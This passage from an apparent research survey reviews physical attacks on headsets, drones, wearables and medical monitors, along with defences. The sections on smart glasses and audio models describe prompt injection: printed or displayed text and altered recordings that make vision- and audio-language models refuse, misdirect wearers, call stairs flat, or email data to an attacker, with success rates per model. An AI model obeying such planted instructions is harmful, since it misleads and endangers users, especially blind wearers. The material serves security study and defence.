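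The researchers put a portable speaker 5 to 10 cm from a stationary headset and played a series of tones at 85 decibels. The accelerometer in a Microsoft HoloLens 2 responded to audible tones and its gyroscope to much higher ones. The sound mostly made the readings fluctuate and had less effect on their average. A Meta Quest 3 showed no clear response, which the researchers tentatively attributed to its casing or the position of its sensors.

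They then repeated the simulation with false readings modelled on these measurements, though the range of average offsets came partly from earlier work. Position errors now stayed within about half a metre, and the first program restarted only when the average offset reached 6.1 m/s², the top of the range. The researchers had steered a simulated headset in chosen directions but did not do this with a real one.

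They did produce the restart on the HoloLens. They mounted the headset on a remote-controlled car, which drove forward for ten seconds while the speaker played a single tone. When the car and the tone stopped, the headset's estimated position jumped back to its starting point. This happened in more than 90% of trials, though the paper does not give the number of trials. While the sound played, virtual objects also sometimes shifted by a few tens of centimetres.

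The same sound had no effect when the headset was still, perhaps because the software can dismiss the fluctuations as noise when no real movement is mixed in with them. This fits poorly with one of the researchers' own demonstrations, in which a virtual keyboard drifted out of reach and jumped back, although they list the user as stationary.

In five trials at each volume setting, the attack also failed below about half of the speaker's maximum volume. If half volume means half the sound pressure, the attack at full volume would stop working at about twice the tested distance, or 10 to 20 cm. Rock music from the same speaker hid much of the tone but did not prevent the restart.

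In one of the other demonstrations, a restart sent a car in a racing game back to the start. In another, it kept a virtual wall in front of a user who should have been able to walk past it. In a third, the wearer was the attacker and used the restart to carry a virtual bomb into someone else's private area. Nobody wore the headset while the sound was playing, so the study does not measure how a wearer's head and its movements would affect the attack, or how soon a wearer would take the headset off.

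### Ultrasound from two metres away

In *False Reality*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reached further with stronger equipment. They tested two Quest 2 headsets with different software versions, a Quest 3, a Pico 4 Pro and a Google Cardboard, which holds a phone. They used ultrasound to disturb the tracking of headsets and hand controllers, and a magnetic coil to disturb the sensor that measures the distance between a headset's two displays.

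| Target | Signal | Successes per device, out of 20 | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset position | Ultrasound | 15 to 19 on four devices | In 15 walks, people went 0.6 m past a safety boundary on average |
| Controller position | Ultrasound | 15 to 20 on four devices | In 15 trials, a robot arm under the user's control ended 0.63 m off on average |
| Display | Magnetic field | 19 or 20 on five devices | 15 people rated their dizziness 1.67 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3 |

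The researchers counted an attempt as a success if it disturbed the tracking or the display, which is much easier than making someone walk into a wall. They also used the best settings they had found for each device.

Tu and colleagues had to watch the device and adjust the sound to stop a gyroscope's false rotations from cancelling out. Jiang and colleagues instead faded the tone from full strength to silence, over and over, which requires no feedback. Each false swing is then slightly weaker than the one before and does not fully cancel it. If the false rotation starts at a peak speed c and oscillates f times a second, a slow fade leaves an error in direction of about

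c / (2πf).

For a peak of one radian per second, that is 1.8° at five oscillations per second and 18° at one oscillation every two seconds. The calculation assumes that each fade begins at the same point in the oscillation, which an attacker cannot arrange without knowing when the sensor takes its samples. Even so, on a Quest 2 mounted on a mannequin's head, the fading tone produced a backward drift of about 0.25 metres per second.

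That is slow enough to escape notice. In a separate test, the researchers used software to slow people's movement through a virtual room, and only one person in ten noticed when it fell to 80% of their real speed, a drift of 0.27 metres per second at an ordinary walking pace. The attacker also doesn't have to follow the wearer's head for long, because the error remains after the sound stops.

The ultrasound worked on a Quest 2 from up to 2.2 metres in the best direction, but only from one metre when it came from below. It also succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts on the Quest 3, which had shown no clear response in *Siren Song*. The two results are compatible because Jiang and colleagues used louder ultrasound, with an amplifier and a speaker made for high frequencies. The earlier search also moved in steps of 50 Hz, and the bands that worked on other devices were only about 50 to 60 Hz wide, so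 it may have reached only the edge of such a band.

The robot-arm result is less alarming than its 100% success rate suggests, because an operator would probably have seen that something was wrong. Two of ten people noticed when the researchers shifted a virtual hand by 9 cm, and the arm ended up about seven times that distance from its intended path. The dizziness score is hard to interpret because the researchers report no rating from the same people without the attack, and virtual reality makes some people dizzy anyway.

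### Text that an AI treats as an instruction

Many smart glasses have an assistant that answers spoken questions about what the camera sees, using a vision-language model that processes the picture and the question together. In physical prompt injection, an attacker puts text in the camera's view, and the model follows that text as though the wearer had said it.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evil Vizier*, tested attacks on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses as sold. When they put stickers on a packet of biscuits, the assistant named a different brand and gave the wrong number of calories. When a screen displayed an advertisement and an instruction to stop describing the image, the assistant said that it could not describe the screen and that Sephora was having a 10% off sale.

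This test shows that the attack can work on a commercial device, but Zhang and colleagues report only single examples, so it doesn't show how often it does. They also describe two failures that happened without an attacker. The assistant gave washing-up instructions without mentioning the phone among the dishes, and suggested a microwave time for a bowl with a metal spoon in it. Their attacks on other headsets and apps relied on malicious code inside the app.

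Physical prompt injection avoids most of the difficulties that attackers face with other sensors. The camera correctly records text that is really there. Unlike a printed patch, a sentence doesn't depend on exact colours and shapes, and it keeps its meaning as long as the model can read it. Different models can read the same English, so the attacker needs no copy of the model and no transferability in the usual sense. Timing is also easy, because a sign can stay on a wall for weeks. The wearer does have to look towards it and, unless the assistant analyses the scene automatically, ask a question at that moment.

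### Twelve models and six scenes

In *Devil in the Lens* (July 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues measured success rates for an attacker who knows the type of place but not what the wearer will ask. They had a language model write instructions of at most 15 words for each scene, then pasted these under stored pictures to find the most effective ones. They printed the best, put them up indoors and took more than 200 photographs with Meta's glasses.

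The researchers gave the photographs to 12 vision-language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. This was a physical laboratory test, because they did not test the assistant built into the glasses.

In three of the six scenes, which involved a practical decision, the text was an instruction to refuse to analyse the scene, give the wrong direction to an exit, or describe the way ahead as flat when there were stairs. In the other three, the instruction was to produce an offensive word, a negative description of a person or a negative account of an event. Each photograph counted as one attempt, and another AI model judged the answers. The table shows six of the models. The distance columns combine different scenes, and the other three columns use bright photographs taken from within two metres.

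| Model | All scenes, 1 m | All scenes, 2.5 m | Refusal | Wrong exit | Stairs called flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7% | 28.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 28.6% | 100% | 23.0% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 29.7% | 3.8% | 53.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 0% | 34.6% | 0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 0% | 30.7% | 0% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11.9% | 7.1% | 0% | 34.6% | 0% |

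Distance affected success most, presumably because the text becomes too small to read, so a bigger sign might work from further away. Dim light and a 45° viewing angle usually mattered less. For Qwen3-VL-235B, dim light lowered success from 55.4% to 48.2%.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable. This holds within the Qwen family, where the smallest model labelled the stairs flat in 19.2% of photographs, but size doesn't explain the differences between companies' models. Newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3 Flash never labelled the stairs flat, but it gave the negative description of a person in 92.3% of photographs, compared with 76.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

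These percentages rest on few photographs, apparently about 26 per scene, since most of the results by scene are multiples of 1/26. The results also omit error rates for the same scenes without the printed text. This matters little for refusals, but a model might occasionally overlook stairs or misread an exit sign without any attack. All these models now have more capable successors, so the figures are better evidence of the type of weakness than of its size in current glasses.

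The researchers also tried to make the text less noticeable by writing it in Chinese or German, or by printing it in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. They do not give separate success rates for these versions. The ink shows up on camera only when someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it, which also makes it visible to people. A foreign language seems more practical where few people read it.

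A wrong answer from smart glasses is more dangerous for blind and partially sighted people, who may use the glasses because they cannot check the scene themselves. A sighted wearer can usually see a hazard such as stairs and ignore the answer.

The main proposed defence looks for suspicious text before the model sees the picture. One program finds all the text, and a language model scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The software blurs any text that scores above 0.7 and passes the picture on. This cut the three 100% rates for Qwen3-VL-235B to between 11.5% and 15.3%. Li and colleagues say the defence has little effect on ordinary use, but they don't report how often it blurs a useful sign.

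Their second defence compares the model's internal representations of the original and blurred pictures, and reduces any unusually large differences. They tested it on two small models in the exit scene, where it lowered the attack's success rate from 34.6% to 7.6% on one and from 3.8% to zero on the other. Blurring alone had produced the same figures, so there is no evidence yet that the extra step helps.

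### Exam papers that ask an AI to refuse

The same weakness could also be a defence against the person wearing the glasses. Kwon (2026) proposed in *SEOYUN* that exam authorities print notices beside the questions asking AI systems not to answer. If a candidate secretly photographed the page, the AI would then refuse to answer.

Kwon has not tested the idea on any model, glasses or candidates. The paper describes a planned test using 88 questions from Korean university entrance exams, which are ready. The main measure is whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the response, since a model could refuse the notice's request and still solve the question.

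A calculation in the paper suggests that such a notice would have to be visible to the candidate. At a reading distance of 35 cm, a person with normal sight can distinguish details of about 0.10 mm. Each pixel of a wide-angle camera image 4,032 pixels across covers about 0.21 mm of the page, or about 0.54 mm if the software shrinks the image to 1,536 pixels. Print too small for the candidate to read would therefore normally be too small for the glasses as well.

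The notice is also harder to make effective than a misleading sign, because the wearer of the glasses knows about it and can crop it out, copy the question by hand or choose a model that ignores such requests. Kwon shows that no notice can work against every candidate and model, because if someone can recover the plain question from the photograph, a model that ignores the notice will answer as it would have without it.

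### Earlier attacks on voice assistants

Voice assistants accept commands from anyone their microphones can pick up, and researchers have long looked for commands that the owner would not hear or understand. Some researchers disguised speech as noise that a voice system could still recognise. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that such attacks often depended on white-box knowledge of one model.

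Attacks using ultrasound or lasers removed this requirement, because they make the microphone output the same kind of signal as an ordinary spoken command, which any speech recogniser will understand. Ultrasound does this by exploiting the microphone's nonlinearity. The University of Texas at San Antonio describes an attack called NUIT, which hides inaudible commands in the audio of a video, such as one on YouTube. It worked against the voice interfaces of popular products.

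There is little public evidence of what manufacturers changed in response to these attacks, so a successful attack on an older phone or speaker does not show whether a current one is vulnerable.

Smart glasses have the same problem. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *AuthGlass* that commercial glasses often rely on the paired phone to confirm who the owner is. Once the glasses are unlocked, this check cannot distinguish the wearer from a bystander or a loudspeaker. They built glasses with microphones around the frame, which pick up the wearer's voice in a different pattern from sounds that come from elsewhere. Using recordings from 42 people, their system recognised whether the wearer was speaking with over 96% accuracy.

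### Altered audio against voice models

Newer assistants may use a large audio-language model, which processes sound directly instead of first converting speech to text. Users can give it a recording and ask it, for example, to summarise a meeting. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) presents an attack on such models. The attacker can alter the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask.

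The altered recording makes the model begin its answer with words the attacker has chosen, such as an agreement to search for something or download a file. The model then tends to carry out what it has just agreed to do. For a chosen response r, the software looks for the altered audio x′ that maximises

E over c of [ log P(r | x′, c) ] − α · ‖x′ − xₑ‖ − β · max(κ − W, 0).

Here c is one of 100 sample user requests, and the first term applies expectation over transformation to these requests instead of to camera angles. The second term keeps the audio close to xₑ, the original clip with natural room echo added. W measures how strongly the audio influences the model's answer compared with the rest of the input, and the third term adds a penalty if W falls below κ. The weights α and β set the importance of the last two terms.

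The software changes the echo in each 0.2-second segment of the recording rather than adding noise, so the result resembles sound in a slightly reverberant room. Chen and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they relied on computed measures of sound quality, not human listeners. They also compared the altered audio with the echoing version of the clip, so the measures do not count the echo itself as a change.

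The attack requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so it works directly only on open models. In digital tests on 13 such models, it succeeded on an average of 79% to 96% of requests that had not been used in the search, depending on the attacker's goal. The attack was much less successful against SpeechGPT, working on 15% to 42% of requests. SpeechGPT represents sound with a vocabulary of only 1,000 units, which gives the attacker fewer ways to make small changes.

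The altered part of a recording can be short. When the researchers changed 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording, 58% of one model's responses wrongly stated that it could not hear the audio. Changing 30 seconds raised this share to 89%.

The researchers also sent altered recordings to three commercial services, two from Mistral and one from Microsoft. They had designed the recordings using open models identical or closely related to the commercial ones.

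| Service | Refused the user's request | Gave the attacker's link | Used a tool as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | 98% | 67% | 58% |
| Mistral Voxtral Mini | 93% | 52% | 65% |
| Mistral Voxtral Small | 65% | 14% | 41% |

For each goal, Chen and colleagues used 50 recordings that had already worked on the open model, so a newly made recording would succeed less often. Attacks on Voxtral Small, which shares its audio-processing part with Voxtral Mini but has a different language model, succeeded less often for every goal. A model with secret weights and no related open model would probably be even harder to attack.

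The researchers sent the recordings to the services as data, and the paper reports no test in which a loudspeaker played them to a microphone. They leave tests on phones, smart speakers and other real devices to future work. Futurism's article nevertheless opens with a background video hijacking a smart speaker or phone, and presents this as something the researchers showed was possible. AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* also credits the team with injecting audio into a live voice chat, an experiment the paper does not describe.

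Playing the audio aloud would add room echo, background noise and loudspeaker distortion. The changes might survive this because they already resemble echo, but they were not designed to. For now, there is better evidence for the danger from recordings that somebody uploads to an assistant or that an automated assistant fetches from the web.

According to Futurism, Mistral did not respond to questions from *IEEE Spectrum*. Microsoft welcomed the research but said that the tests involved "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", whereas developers can add protection when they build the model into an app. In the quoted statement, Microsoft did not mention any change to the model. Its distinction is fair, because an app can require the user's approval before it sends or downloads anything. In the tests on open models, Voxtral Mini often prompted for confirmation before emailing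 the user's calendar to the attacker, and that attack succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 95% on another model.

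## Filters, redundant sensors and other defences

An assistant that requires confirmation before sending someone's calendar can stop an attack that has already succeeded against its model. Many products also have safeguards closer to the sensor. Engineers added most of these to cope with vibration, noise and broken parts, but they also block many attacks that work on a bare sensor.

### Twelve attacks on drones, tried again

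*A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) retested 12 well-known attacks on drones and other robotic vehicles. The team had reported most of these attacks to the developers of three popular open-source control programs. Some developers replied that up-to-date hardware and well-tuned filters already counter the attacks, while others replied that hardware designers should deal with them.

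The 12 attacks are six methods, each at two strengths:

- false satellite-navigation signals
- jamming of the real satellite signals
- sound aimed at accelerometers and gyroscopes
- magnetic fields aimed at the compass
- radio interference on the wiring between the sensors and the processor
- images projected onto the ground below a camera that measures the vehicle's movement

The "demonstrated" form of an attack does only what earlier researchers had achieved in experiments, such as disturbing one of a drone's motion sensors. The "worst-case" form goes beyond those experiments and completely corrupts every sensor of that kind.

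Six of the 12 attacks failed at first. In one test, the researchers put a transmitter of false GPS signals less than a metre from a drone's receiver, but the drone's estimate of its position did not change. The receiver also used other countries' navigation satellites, and the control software compared the receiver's output with data from the motion sensors. The attack worked after the researchers fitted a GPS-only receiver and set the software to give the motion sensors less weight. A real attacker could not make these changes and would have to find a drone that already had this setup.

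Kim and colleagues sorted such conditions into seven types: the kind of vehicle, its sensors, the control program, the software version, the flight mode, the settings and the surroundings. Sound that crashed a simulated drone had no effect on a ground rover, which does not have to balance. False readings also had little effect in a manual flight mode, where the drone follows the pilot's commands. A magnetic field crashed a simulated drone running an old version of the ArduPilot control program, made one running a later version lose height, and had no visible effect on one running the newest. A drone with three gyroscopes tilted briefly when the attack corrupted one or two of them, then recovered because the software switched to an intact one.

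With the right conditions and stronger or longer signals, 11 of the 12 attacks worked. The exception was a magnetic field aimed at a single compass, whose readings the software gives little weight. The paper's headline average is 4.4 types of condition per attack, but its detailed results give 4.2 for ArduPilot and 2.8 for PX4, another control program.

### How many real drones meet the conditions

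The researchers then checked 30,059 logs that users had posted online, and concluded that an average of 57.08% of users are vulnerable. That overstates the evidence, because the study counted logs rather than users, and 29,958 of the logs came from PX4 and only 101 from ArduPilot. For an attacker who doesn't know how a vehicle is set up, the study's averages over all 12 attacks range from 21% to 47%, depending on the control program and the attacker's goal, so the 57.08% probably leaves out attacks that never worked.

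The table shows the share of logs that met every condition for a crash.

| Attack | ArduPilot, demonstrated | ArduPilot, worst case | PX4, demonstrated | PX4, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | 0% | 58.41% | 0% | 60.98% |
| Satellite jamming | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sound at motion sensors | 0% | 64.35% | 60.93% | 60.93% |
| Magnetic field at compass | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
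| Interference on sensor wiring | 64.35% | 64.35% | 60.98% | 60.98% |
| Projected images | 0% | 0% | 0.64% | 0.64% |

Most of the PX4 figures are close to 61% because they mainly reflect the share of logs from a suitable vehicle in an autonomous flight mode. For ArduPilot, interference on the wiring was the only demonstrated attack whose crash conditions appeared in any of the 101 logs. Other attacks could cause a crash, but only in rarer setups. Sound, for example, needed an old software version and a drone with a single set of motion sensors. The researchers had no transmitter powerful enough to reproduce the interference on the wiring, so they estimated the sensor errors from another team's video and simulated them.

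PX4 was more vulnerable to sound partly because it turns off a filter inside the motion sensor chips and its own software can remove at most nine interfering frequencies, compared with 72 for ArduPilot.

The crashes happened in simulation. The researchers recorded false readings from real sensors where they could, fed them into a simulator, and made them stronger, longer or earlier until the attack succeeded. They also ran 33 physical tests on flight-control boards at close range, and the results agreed with the simulations. For the sound tests, they removed the boards' shielding and pointed a speaker straight at the sensors from about 15 cm away. The study is good evidence about which safeguards matter, but much weaker evidence that someone on the ground could bring down a passing drone.

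### Safeguards that caused crashes

Some of the simulated crashes happened because the software misidentified the attack. When sound corrupted all of an ArduPilot drone's motion sensors, the software classified the false readings as heavy vibration and switched to a simpler, less accurate way of estimating the drone's position, and the drone lost control. With that response turned off, the drone stayed stable for about 50 seconds longer. The software then rejected the correct satellite position because it disagreed with the motion sensors. With that check also turned off, the software rejected the compass for the same reason, and the drone turned sharply and crashed.

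ArduPilot's response was to hand control to the pilot, which would have helped, but it had the strictest trigger. PX4 waited until the drone had tilted by more than 60° and then sent a warning or released a parachute, too late for either to help. When Kim and colleagues changed both programs to hand over control earlier, the simulated drones stayed fairly stable.

A watch has a simpler fallback than a drone because it can stop showing a reading it cannot verify. This is reasonable for a step count, but if a watch also stops checking for a lost pulse whenever its readings look odd, an attacker can prevent an emergency call just by making the readings look odd.

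### When a system absorbs a false reading

According to Xiao and colleagues, feedback control, sensor fusion and learned perception determine whether a false reading affects the whole product. Each can absorb an error or make it worse.

A feedback controller keeps adjusting a system until the sensor reading matches a target. If the true value is x and an attack adds a steady error a, the controller aims for

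x + a = target, so x = target − a.

When a controller acts on a false reading, the real quantity settles off target by the size of the error, while the display shows the target. In the radio attack that raised an incubator's temperature reading by 3.4 °C, the controller would keep the infant 3.4 °C too cold if the error lasted and nothing else intervened.

Rapidly alternating errors have little effect on flight controllers, and work cited by Xiao and colleagues puts the threshold at about five cycles a second. Feedback also makes readings easier to check, because the software can use its latest motor commands to predict roughly what the sensors should report. An insulin pump that sets doses from a worn glucose sensor also has a feedback loop, unlike a watch that only counts steps.

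Sensor fusion combines several readings of the same quantity. In a simple version with two sensors,

estimate = w·y₁ + (1 − w)·y₂, where w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

Here y₁ and y₂ are the readings, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of their usual errors. The less accurate sensor gets less weight. An attack that adds a to the first reading moves the estimate by w·a.

Suppose a car's satellite receiver is usually accurate to 1 metre and its lidar to 0.5 metres, so the satellite reading has a weight of 0.2 in the position estimate. A false shift of 10 metres in that reading moves the estimate by 2 metres. On a road with few landmarks, the lidar's error might grow to 3 metres. This raises the satellite reading's weight to 0.9, and the same attack moves the estimate by 9 metres. Real systems also discard readings that jump suddenly, so an attacker would have to increase the shift gradually.

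Xiao and colleagues describe two studies that exploited a system's reliance on one dominant sensor. In one, false satellite signals took over a self-driving system's position estimate when both its lidar and its motion sensors were uncertain. In the other, false signals in a single sensor corrupted a tilt measurement that combined a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a compass. The number of sensors on a specification sheet is therefore a poor guide to security unless the reader also knows how the software weights them in bad conditions.

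Learned perception can ignore a lot of random noise. It can also reject a signal that reaches the sensor intact. A replayed voice command sent by ultrasound, for instance, may fail a smart speaker's check of who is talking. But an attacker can search for a signal that exploits the model's particular weaknesses. Optimising the thermal coat's patches made them about three times as effective as placing them at random. Memory can also help either the attacker or the defender, as with the cars that remember road signs.

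### The price of added protection

Xiao and colleagues rated defences against out-of-band signals by cost, upkeep and effect on normal use. The ratings are for sensors in general and are not specific to wearables.

| Defence | Cost | Effect on normal use | Upkeep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against aliasing | Low | Low | Low | Does not remove a steady shift caused by saturation |
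| Stronger filters | Medium | Medium | High | May remove part of the real signal |
| Shielding | Medium | Medium | Medium | Has to leave an opening for what the sensor measures |
| Randomized sampling | Low | Medium | Low | Replaces a false signal with noise |
| Redundant sensors | High | High | High | Interference through shared wiring can reach them all |
| Anomaly detection | Medium | Medium | High | False alarms |

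**Shielding** is hardest where the sensor needs contact with the outside world. A microphone needs a hole for sound, a pulse sensor needs a window for light, and a watch needs an antenna that radio waves can reach. A drone's control board needs no window, but according to Kim and colleagues, fully shielding it traps heat that can impair the electronics.

Filters against aliasing have to act before the converter samples the signal. A designer could block nearly everything above 20 Hz, since human movement is mostly slower, but this could remove sharp impacts that a fall detector might need. A filter after the amplifier cannot undo saturation, so the amplifier would need a wider range or another filter in front of it.

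**Randomized sampling** is a defence against aliasing, which made a 5,000 Hz vibration look like a constant acceleration to a sensor taking 100 samples a second. One cycle of that vibration lasts 0.2 milliseconds. If the sensor delays each sample by a random time between zero and 0.2 milliseconds, each sample falls at a random point in the cycle, and the errors average zero. The delay is too short to affect the measurement of walking.

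The errors in individual samples remain, however. For a vibration of strength A, the typical error in an average of N samples is

A / √(2N).

If A is 1 g, averaging 50 samples reduces the error to 0.1 g, but it would also erase the steps, because 50 samples take half a second, the length of a step. Averaging ten samples preserves more of the movement but leaves an error of about 0.22 g. The attacker can still make the reading inaccurate, but can no longer choose its value.

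Faster sampling would provide more readings to average, but it uses power. Shao and colleagues measured this on the pulse sensor of their research wristband:

| Samples per second | Power used by the pulse sensor |
|---|---|
| 25 | 41.9 mW |
| 128 | 51.5 mW |
| 512 | 90.0 mW |

At 25 samples a second, the battery lasted 25.8 hours. If only the pulse sensor used power, 512 samples a second would cut that to about 12 hours. The actual drop would be smaller because other parts use power too. Sampling faster should also take less extra power with an accelerometer than with a pulse sensor, because an accelerometer has no LEDs.

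**A dummy sensor** is a matching circuit that picks up the same interference as the real sensor but does not respond to what the sensor is supposed to measure. *Transduction Shield* (Tu, Tida and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding one as a defence against radio interference. If the real sensor records s + e, where s is the true signal and e is the error from interference, subtracting the dummy's reading of e leaves s. If the match is imperfect and the dummy records only 90% of the interference, a tenth of the error remains.

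The second circuit takes up space, and it has to sit close enough to the first to receive the same interference. This defence would be harder to use against sound aimed at an accelerometer, because sound works by moving the mass inside the sensor, and a dummy with a similar mass would also respond to the wearer's movements.

A related defence switches the sensor's own light or power on and off in a secret pattern, so any signal received during the off periods must come from outside. Like ambient light cancellation, this would defeat a flickering lamp but not the FakePPG panel.

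**Redundant sensors** are common on drones. Only 2.37% of the logs that Kim and colleagues collected came from a vehicle with a single set of motion sensors. A watch has much less room for extra sensors. As a compromise, Xiao and colleagues suggest building several masses with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer, so that a single tone could not disturb them all.

### Pulse against movement

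A wearable can also compare the signals it already measures, which needs no new hardware. If the accelerometer records ten minutes of running while the pulse reading stays at 60 beats per minute, one of them is probably wrong. To pass this check, an attacker would have to fake both signals consistently.

Genuine pulse and motion readings often disagree, which is a problem for defences that compare them. A cyclist's pulse is high while the wrist is nearly still, and a frightened person's pulse rises while they sit. Somebody drying dishes moves their wrist a lot without much effort. Movement also disturbs the pulse sensor, and the pulse takes time to respond to exercise.

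Even a small error rate causes many false warnings if a device checks all day. Suppose a watch compares the two signals once a minute and wrongly finds a mismatch 1% of the time. The wearer would get about 14 false warnings a day, and attacks are so rare that practically every warning would be false. Shao and colleagues' wristband checks its wearer's identity every two seconds, and its model rejected the rightful wearer in 11.77% of time windows. That would be more than 200 false rejections an hour, so the researchers smoothed the results by taking a majority over several windows, which makes the display steadier but slows its response to a real change.

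Published evaluations often omit this cost, as with the text-blurring defence for smart glasses.

### A detector that missed a third of the false data

In *DSTAN-Med*, Hasan, Islam and Hossain (2026) trained a neural network to detect false data in medical recordings. One part of the network looks for breakdowns in the relationships between sensors' readings, and another looks for unusual changes over time. The researchers tested it on two hospital datasets and on WESAD, which has recordings from 15 healthy people who wore sensors on the chest and wrist.

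The researchers tested this digitally, adding spikes, frozen readings, slow drifts and constant offsets to the stored recordings, one channel at a time. For the smallest changes, the network found 68.2% of the false data in the wearable recordings, compared with 60.8% for the best older method. The network's alarms were correct 84.4% of the time.

Neither figure predicts how well the network would perform on a watch. The final test used data from only two or three people, 15% of the total, and the network had trained on the same four kinds of change that it was tested on. Attacks were also common in the data, with a new one starting after an average of about 20 clean samples, or less than a second. In ordinary use, where nearly all data are genuine, far fewer than 84.4% of alarms would be correct. The network classifies windows of 0.6 seconds, so even a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce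 1,440 false alarms a day if the windows did not overlap.

To reduce false alarms, a final filter cancels any alarm if all the readings are physically plausible and none has changed implausibly fast. The filter raised the share of correct alarms on the wearable data by 4.2 percentage points. Its limits are wide, and for the hospital data they allow any heart rate from 20 to 300 beats per minute. False data that stay within the limits can never cause an alarm, which an attacker could exploit. Hasan and colleagues argue that the attacker would need to know the patient's current condition to do this, but their attacker can intercept the data stream and could presumably read it. Replayed genuine data would also stay within the limits as easily as fresh data.

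The network has 2.1 million parameters, which would take up 2.1 MB at one byte each. The researchers want a version under 200 KB for wearables and implants. They did not test the detector against attackers who know how it works. Such attackers can be much more successful. For example, adversarial clothing designed against two defences also beat most of the others.

### Replayed heartbeats that silence an alarm

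Replay is the hardest attack to detect in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, which tests detectors on 627 intensive-care recordings that contain both an ECG and a pulse signal. This test is also digital, but it goes further than most by running a simple heart alarm on each recording with and without the attack, which shows whether the false data would have changed what staff were told.

One version of the alarm uses the ECG alone. The other sounds only if the ECG and the pulse signal agree, a common way to reduce false alarms in intensive care, where up to 86% of alarms can be false.

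| | ECG alone | Both signals must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Normal windows that set off the alarm | 15% | 3.7% |
| Stopped hearts detected | 88% | 65% |
| Extremely slow hearts detected | 85% | 56% |
| Extremely fast hearts detected | 82% | 20% |
| Alarms suppressed by replaying old pulse data | 0% | 38% |
| Alarms suppressed by replaying both signals together | 32% | 48% |

Requiring both signals to agree before the alarm goes off removes most false alarms but misses more real emergencies, even without an attack. It also lets someone who controls only the pulse signal block an alarm. If either signal could set off the alarm alone, an attacker would have to silence both to block it, but could cause a false alarm with just one. For a device that calls for help when a heart stops, a missed alarm is worse than a false one, but frequent false calls would make people turn the feature off.

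The replayed stretch can be as short as two seconds. The alarm for a stopped heart requires four seconds without a beat, so a few replayed heartbeats in the middle of a pause can be enough to keep the alarm from sounding.

Six detectors and a separate check on the timing between ECG and pulse could hardly distinguish the coordinated replay from the original recording. Given one altered and one clean window, they would have picked the altered one 50% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The timing check failed even when the attacker replayed only the pulse signal, because the natural variation in ten seconds of intensive-care data hid a two-second mismatch.

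The 48% figure comes from only 47 windows in which the alarm would otherwise have sounded. The benchmark measured detection on different windows, recorded before the emergencies, so it did not directly show that a single attack could both silence an alarm and escape detection. The alarm was also a reference program, not a commercial monitor.

A classifier trained on labelled examples recognised attacks very well, but it also labelled 71 of 92 windows with genuine heart emergencies as attacks and identified only two correctly. A monitor that ignored every window labelled as an attack would miss most of these emergencies.

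In both medical studies, the attacker alters data after the sensor has recorded it. Cryptographic authentication between the sensor and the monitor could block that attacker without checking whether a heartbeat looks genuine, but it would not stop someone who holds a panel under the pulse sensor.

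## Who would attack a worn device, and the record of incidents

Which of these defences are worth adopting depends on which attackers are likely. The table compares four attackers by whether they would bother to use a computed signal, meaning sound, light or another physical signal that software has optimised to fool the device's model.

| Attacker | Access | Possible gain | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
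| The wearer | The device itself, for as long as they like | Insurance discounts, prizes, a false record of activity, sleep or heart rhythm | Shake the device, or let someone else wear it |
| A thief | The device, until the owner blocks it | Resale, or access to data and payments | Sell it for parts, or watch the owner enter the code |
| A person nearby | Minutes near a stranger's wrist, or whole nights for a carer | A missed alarm, a false call for help | Take the device off, or let the battery run down |
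| A remote intruder | An account, a phone or a server, perhaps with many people's data | Ransom, data to sell, harm to many people at once | Steal a password, then change or block the data |

Attackers nearly always have an easier method than fooling the sensor. One exception, as with stored ECGs, is a wearer who wants a false record of an irregular heart rhythm. The wearer would need either a friend with an irregular rhythm to wear the device or a panel like FakePPG. A thief could in principle use the same panel to open a pulse lock, though few products have one. In both cases the panel imitates a real pulse, so it doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the model.

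A carer who wants to hide a patient's symptoms has a reason to prefer false readings to missing ones, because a doctor may ask about a gap in the data. The carer could produce false readings by wearing the watch, without attacking its sensors. A stranger can't do that, and would need equipment that is often loud, bulky or limited to close range. A remote intruder could play sound through the victim's own phone to interfere with the watch's sensors, but anyone who controls the phone can probably alter the data more directly.

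### Faked steps

Of all potential attackers, wearers have by far the best-documented record of cheating. Fortune (2016), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that people were attaching trackers to hamster wheels, power tools, ceiling fans and dogs to win office fitness contests. CBS 58's *Fitbit users find creative hacks to cheat the system* quotes a man whose step count could lower his insurance payments. He put his company-issued tracker in a sock and ran it in an unheated clothes dryer for an hour and a half, and it recorded 11,000 steps. That is about 7,300 steps an hour, more than twice the rate Trippel and colleagues achieved with sound.

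The dryer needs no special equipment, and the alternatives are cheap too. Boing Boing's *Cheap phone rocker for boosting your daily step count* (2019) describes a cradle that rocks a phone and costs about $2, less than the speaker in the sound experiment. Some Chinese insurers reportedly give discounts to people who reach a daily step target. Boing Boing and Cult of Mac's *Sneaky iPhone accessory gains users a health insurance discount* both rely on the technology writer Matthew Brennan for this story, so they don't confirm it independently.

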